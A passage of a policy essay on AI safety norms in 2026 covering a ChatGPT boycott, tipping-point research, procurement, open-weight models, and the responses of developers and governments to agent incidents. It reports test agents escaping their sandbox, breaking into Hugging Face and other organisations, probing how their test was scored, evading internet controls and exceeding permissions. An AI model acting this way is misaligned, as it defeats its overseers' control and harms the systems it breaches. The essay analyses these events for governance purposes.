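The boycott does not explain all of this. Claude had already climbed from outside the top 100 apps into the top 20 during February, after Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI's plan to show ads in ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) dates the steepest growth in paying subscribers to late January and February, and attributes part of that growth to new coding and office tools.

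ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market was already falling before the boycott, from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026). By Apptopia's figures, it lost 15 points between August 2025 and February 2026, about 2.5 a month, and 11 points between January and September 2026, about 1.4 a month. If the figures for the two periods are comparable, ChatGPT lost share more slowly in the period that included the boycott than in the months before it.

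Outside the United States, the protest barely shows in usage figures. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a record 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions worldwide in September. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), a Russian article on the same estimates, puts Claude's share of visits at 6.8 per cent and the United States' share of all traffic at only 8.8 per cent. Claude's momentum in the United States had also weakened by then. Its daily desktop sessions fell in July and August, while ChatGPT recovered after OpenAI launched new products, according to Asianet Newsable's *a16z report*.

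### What the protest achieved

OpenAI kept the contract but within days promised the extra wording on surveillance. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". The company is unlikely to have felt a loss of revenue so soon, so this looks more like a response to complaints than to customers leaving. Some of its employees had also objected, so it is hard to say how much consumers contributed.

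Some of the protesters had motives other than defending a safety norm. Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT’ Movement* (2026) lists further grievances from QuitGPT's website, including political donations by OpenAI's leaders and the US immigration service's alleged use of OpenAI's technology. Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) found that the campaign was still active in June and by then objected more generally to OpenAI's power and ambitions.

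Users can also protest against caution. In April 2025 many complained that an update had made OpenAI's model GPT-4o absurdly flattering, and the company withdrew the update after a week. That August, however, users fought to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) finds that some depended on it for work and others felt attached to it as a companion, and that anger at losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a campaign. OpenAI restored the model for paying users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that in October Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of care for users' mental health, and announced a new version that could again behave like a friend.

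Some campaigners argued about principles. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted their posts by theme and put 9.69 per cent under user rights and AI governance, which included how far a provider may change a model people rely on. That is a reasonable question, but a right to keep a familiar model could conflict with a developer's duty to withdraw an unsafe one. OpenAI responded to users in each case, so whether users' influence improves safety depends on what they want.

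### Whether a committed minority is enough

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) showed in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* that a determined minority can change everyone's behaviour. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

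The researchers then added confederates who always used a new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, the old name survived, and on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new one at the end. The largest of these minorities was 21 per cent. In the other five groups, where confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the ordinary players switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

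A small increase matters so much because each player who switches makes the others more likely to switch. Suppose a player remembers the last 12 partners, as in the researchers' model, and switches if at least seven of them used the new name. If 15 per cent of a large group use it, the player has about a 0.07 per cent chance of switching. At 25 per cent, the chance is about 1.4 per cent, roughly 20 times higher.

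Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal threshold, and there are good reasons not to apply it to chatbots. The players in their experiment had equal power and gained only by matching one another. A ChatGPT user loses little if a neighbour prefers Claude, so one person's departure gives others little reason to follow. Players also saw each partner's choice immediately, whereas consumers cannot see how a developer tests its models.

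Above all, the players set the convention themselves, whereas a few sellers set the safety rules in the chatbot market. Sensor Tower (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026. A seller that loses a quarter of its customers over a contract doesn't have to change anything if the contract is worth more than those customers' business.

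Customers also have unequal influence. In August 2026, only 4.5 per cent of American consumers were paying for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and the top tenth of spenders accounted for roughly half of observed consumer spending on AI. Free users matter to advertisers and investors, but they have no subscription to cancel. A few large buyers acting together might have more influence than millions of free users.

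### What people say and what businesses ask for

In a Gallup survey of American adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Only 9 per cent prioritised speed. Less than a year later, most ChatGPT users kept using the product during a boycott over limits on surveillance and weapons.

This isn't necessarily hypocrisy. A law would bind every developer at once, whereas someone who switches chatbots takes on the drawbacks alone and has no effect on the other developers. Respondents may also have trusted OpenAI's assurances. But people don't have to make any sacrifice when they tell a survey they would accept one, so their answers are a better guide to how they might vote than to what they will buy.

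Businesses have more bargaining power than individual users, and procurement staff who can read suppliers' documents. Many large buyers send suppliers security questionnaires or ask for certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI systems. These requirements mostly protect the buyer. A bank wants assurance that a supplier will not leak its customers' records, but has less reason to ask whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its risks, not how dangerous its models are. Public bodies set similar requirements. For example, the US budget office's April 2025 rules on buying AI bar suppliers from training commercial models on agencies' non-public data without consent.

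Spending records don't show businesses punishing OpenAI either. According to data from the payments company Ramp, reported by Digiday, 56 per cent of organisations that bought generative AI were paying Anthropic by March 2026, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. OpenAI's share was 84 per cent, only slightly less than before. If both figures cover the same group of organisations, at least 40 per cent were paying both companies. Businesses had mostly added Anthropic without dropping OpenAI, and Anthropic's popular coding tools would explain that just as well as its principles do.

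A second supplier still makes a business's threat to leave more credible, because a business that already uses two can drop one quickly. Centola's experiment may also fit business buyers better than consumers. Buyers save effort if they all ask for the same evidence, and suppliers would rather answer one set of questions than many. If enough large banks or hospitals asked for independent test results, others might copy the request because it had become standard.

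### Models that users can download

Banning an account doesn't stop someone from using a model they have downloaded. The developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but would have to find the offender and go to court to enforce it. Users can retrain a downloaded model to weaken its refusals, and a later version that fixes a flaw protects only those who choose to install it.

Downloadable models also put pressure on providers that keep theirs private. A customer whose request is refused can switch to a model that won't refuse it, so a strict provider may lose business without preventing the harm. But downloadable models have real benefits. Outside researchers can examine them, a hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, and nobody can take away a model that people depend on, the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

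Providers keep some control over models whose weights are public, because the largest models need expensive hardware and many people use them through a company that hosts them. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but Graphite estimates that DeepSeek's own website and app still receive about 3 billion visits a month, and DeepSeek can refuse requests and close accounts there. Hosting companies can do the same. People who run smaller models on their own computers follow a safety norm only if they agree with it or fear the law.

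## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

In 2026 developers lost control of AI agents they were testing, and the agents broke into several organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to. If visible failures lead to lasting rules, as the historical view holds, these incidents should have strengthened the norms on testing, control and reporting. Within five months developers had stopped some of their work, let in outside evaluators and signed new agreements. But two companies made most of the changes in conduct, and none of the agreements has a penalty for breaking it.

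### The attack on Hugging Face and the breaches at Anthropic

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

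Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little financial damage. Amodei thinks people should worry about it anyway, because more capable agents with the same faults could do far more damage. He fears that within six to 12 months a group of such agents could be able to take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess by the head of a rival company, Anthropic, but Anthropic had reported similar, less serious failures of its own.

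The norm of reporting serious incidents held up fairly well. Anthropic disclosed its breaches ten days after OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents, which suggests OpenAI's incident led Anthropic to check its own tests or publish what it had found. OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence that the norm held, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

The norm of careful testing had been weaker. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the attack and that executives had wanted faster testing. If the report is right, people at OpenAI already believed the company should take more care, so the attack exposed a failure to follow an existing norm, and declaring that norm again would do little to fix the failure.

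### What the companies stopped, and for how long

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, a September post about its latest model. The Associated Press and Reuters reported OpenAI's later decisions. Anthropic announced its first pause in a post on 31 August and the others on 30 November.

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
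| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with tools | From late September, until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved |
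| Anthropic | Early training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | The general release of new frontier models | Until it is better at flagging misuse |

The August pauses did not solve OpenAI's problem. On 20 September, about three weeks after the company restarted its largest run, an agent in training got around its internet controls and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India gave this as the reason for the wider pause that followed, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

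Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. Outsiders could see that managers took the danger seriously enough to accept delays, but couldn't tell whether they had fixed the fault before resuming.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a safety norm guided OpenAI when following it was costly. In internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was permitted to do, and the company gave up a planned launch while its rivals kept releasing models. But OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful. California was investigating it, and by the end of September a class action accused it of breaking the state's computer crime law in the attack on Hugging Face. Releasing a model that it knew might exceed its permissions would have helped the plaintiffs' case.

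### Amodei's essay and the pledge of embedded evaluators

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. An employees' letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to which he linked, had already made the phrase somewhat familiar. He was not asking companies to stop training models. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about how a powerful one might go wrong. Now that models can deceive people and attack computers, he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

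His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need help from governments, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI soon made the same pledge.

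Five days later Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the company then winning the race was in no position to set its speed. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but thinks this is a reason for public regulation. As realists would point out, a leader can gain from a general slowdown. Amodei's plan partly answers the objection, since he wants governments to require other companies to admit evaluators too, but until governments do, each company sets the terms of its own supervision.

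Anthropic put its pledge into effect within about five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR's six staff have office space, company computers and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings without prior approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customers' data and details of how it builds its models, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

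Other evaluators have weaker rights. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and in October only METR was at the top. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish freely. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level, where it runs narrow checks and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results. So when a developer says that outsiders have checked its model, it may or may not have had the power to keep their findings secret.

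Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

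The terms announced in October address part of this criticism, because an evaluator that can publish without permission can embarrass a company. But Gyges is right that the evaluator has no authority over the company. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss those supervisors, Anthropic can end METR's access, although it would have to explain why.

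The access also seems to be narrower than the pledge implied. After Amodei's second essay, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the laboratories on his blog for letting evaluators in, but wrote that they were withholding some of the access an employee has to protect their intellectual property. He counts both Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises as only partly kept. Even so, outsiders had more access to a leading developer's work in December than in July, and the July attack had happened during internal testing, which customers never see.

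### Three agreements compared

Between September and December, the main developers took part in three agreements. These differ a good deal in their terms and in what each company would have to do to comply.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September, with milestones set on 3 December | 9 November | 4 December |
| Signatories | President Trump; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | By Government.nl's list, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom; Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia | No official list; Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI took part |
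| Who did not join | Microsoft, Amazon and all developers outside the United States | The United States and China; Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI | Press reports do not name Meta or xAI among those taking part |
| Main duties | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment; stop them from getting into other systems; have a board committee review compliance | Disclose capabilities and known risks; be able to shut models down; share information on serious incidents | Build AI that is safe, honest and transparent; keep humans in control; share responsibility for foreseeable harm |
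| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None | None |
| Outside checks | An auditor that the company hires | Independent evaluators "where appropriate"; oversight by national authorities | None set up |
| Sanctions | None announced | None | None |

Only the White House Accord sets deadlines. CNA reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce controls on its models. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes the accord itself as non-binding. Even without penalties, the deadlines are useful because journalists and members of Congress will know when to ask what a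 company has done.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is more demanding of developers in some respects. Companies and governments agree to report the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models. The full text applies this to training and internal use as well as to released products, so it would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But developers have promised only to have a way of stopping a model, and each will decide when to use it.

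CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacked effective enforcement, according to Stanciuc. The criticism is fair. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement, and BetaKit notes that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The declaration's strongest wording commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds little in a country whose authorities have set none. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

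CeSIA's criticism applies even more to the Dumfries House Principles. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains that the principles came out of confidential discussions and are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. LaCasse refers to signatories, but Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the document does not list them. Nobody can hold a company to the principles while it is unclear whether that company signed them.

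The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes the principles as stating that "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". After July 2026, a developer will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen an attack by its own agents. The principles do not make developers legally liable, but critics could quote this sentence against a company that had endorsed the principles.

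Only Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all three agreements. They were also the two developers that had disclosed attacks by their agents, so the incidents may have made them more willing to commit. They may equally have wanted to influence rules they expected governments to make anyway. Meta signed only the accord, the only agreement to which its home government was a party.

### What had changed by December

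What leaders said changed most. The American vice-president had dismissed worries about safety in 2025, but in September 2026 Trump signed an accord on controls and audits. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans have to remain in control of this technology" (WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*). George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, told IT-Online that developers had a responsibility to let safety determine the pace of progress. The Dumfries House Principles referred to "potential existential risks", and neither Google DeepMind nor Nvidia seems to have objected.

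Such statements can still be useful. Once a developer's executive has said that safety should set the pace, critics can hold the company to that standard if it later rushes a release. But the statements are easy to make, and the accord's signatories did not all mean the same thing by safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that safety and innovation did not conflict. Amodei was asking companies to give up some speed for safety, which makes sense only if the two do conflict.

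Fewer practices had changed, and most of them were at Anthropic and OpenAI. Besides admitting METR and delaying its next model, Anthropic says it moved more than 100 employees from its main development teams to alignment and security and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Many of those vulnerabilities could be trivial. Moving staff is a better sign of commitment because it takes people away from building the next product.

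The accord had changed little by then. Its first deadlines were still weeks away, so a signatory could have done nothing since September without missing one. The Paris Call was a month old. It should eventually be easy to check whether its public repository contains comparable results from several developers.

Enforcement changed the least. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". He said that investigators would catch people who misused AI, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers. The agencies he named are better suited to pursuing criminals and spies than to dealing with a developer that has tested its own model carelessly.

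Private plaintiffs and state officials moved faster. The class action and California's lawsuit both rely mainly on laws that predate all three agreements. Before going public, Anthropic warned investors that its chatbots could bring "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that autonomous systems could increase the potential for harm. By December, AI companies may have become more cautious from fear of lawsuits than from fear of breaking a declaration.

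### Which changes the incidents caused

A change that followed an incident may have happened without it. The strongest evidence that the incident caused the change is the company's stated reason or a clause that closely matches the incident.

OpenAI's pauses pass this test, since it stopped training in response to what its agents had done. The wording of the White House Accord also points to the summer's events. Companies must ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which closely describes the attack on Hugging Face. The Paris Call's signatories also recognised the value of sharing information about "AI control incidents". The idea of sharing information about incidents is much older, but by November there was a widely known example of one.

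The incidents explain only part of Amodei's call to slow down. The first of his two reasons was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because developers were using it to build its successors. He might have written a similar essay without the attack. Anthropic had also worked with outside evaluators before the incidents, and METR had reviewed several of its risk reports over the previous year. The incidents probably turned occasional reviews into continuing access.

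Amodei said that no security incident prompted the November delay in training, but the Hugging Face attack may still have influenced it. In September he had told all frontier developers to behave as if the attack had happened to them, and a company that follows that advice will take precautions before it has an incident of its own.

The diplomatic agreements had longer histories. The Paris Call cites the G7's code of conduct and the promises made in Seoul in 2024 as its groundwork. The National reports that King Charles's September meeting at Dumfries House came just after Amodei's essay. Bringing so many executives to Scotland at a few days' notice would have been difficult, so planning had probably begun before the essay appeared.

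By December leaders also had newer reasons to worry. Burnham pointed to a recent surge in cyberattacks, and the White House was reassuring people that recent discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. Some of officials' actions that month would have made sense even if OpenAI's agents had never left their test environment.

On this evidence, the incidents sped up changes that some people already wanted and made the promises more specific, but did not create an authority that could order a developer to stop. That matches the nuclear cases, in which governments quickly adopted rules they were already close to accepting. The damage was also much smaller than in most of those cases, so it is unsurprising that governments gave up so little.

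### Pressure from competitors and politicians

Reports up to 5 December mention no company withdrawing from any of the agreements or sending its evaluators away. But not all competitors had slowed down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said the last one led an independent ranking of coding agents. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by then, and Anthropic stopped general releases 12 days later.

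Google broke no promise by releasing its models, because none of the three agreements limits when a company may release one. It may have tested them thoroughly. But its releases show how little the agreements protect a developer that decides to wait. Theorists of reciprocity would expect Anthropic and OpenAI to become less willing to wait if they lost customers to Google while holding back.

Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up almost half of that lead. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, and six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of that. By his figures, the immediate pressure on a cautious American company comes mainly from other American companies. Congress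 could remove much of that pressure by imposing the same delay on all American companies, without an agreement with China.

Amodei proposed this in his second essay. He wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, replied that Amodei had thought about how to control AI but not about how to control the officials who would regulate it. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but the government agency regulating those models could still favour the firms it knows best. Both Karpf and Le Pogam distrust Anthropic to design public regulation, although Karpf wants more of it and Le Pogam wants less.

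Trump still opposed a federal law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". This opposition did not undo anything the companies had already done, but it kept their promises voluntary. The prospects for a law could improve in January, when Democrats were due to take control of Congress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates had published proposals for legislation by 4 December.

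Not all politicians who worry about AI want developers to slow down. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the White House for security standards for autonomous agents and for faster development of AI tools to defend against cyberattacks. Both requests are reasonable responses to the incidents, but they could conflict if the best defensive tool were a powerful model that its developer had not finished testing.

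Britain wants to take the question to the G20, whose presidency it was due to assume in January 2027. Burnham hopes leaders will approve a global AI agreement at a summit in Manchester that November. He will need the support of the United States and China, G20 members that did not sign the Paris Call and have so far been the least willing to accept outside limits on their developers.
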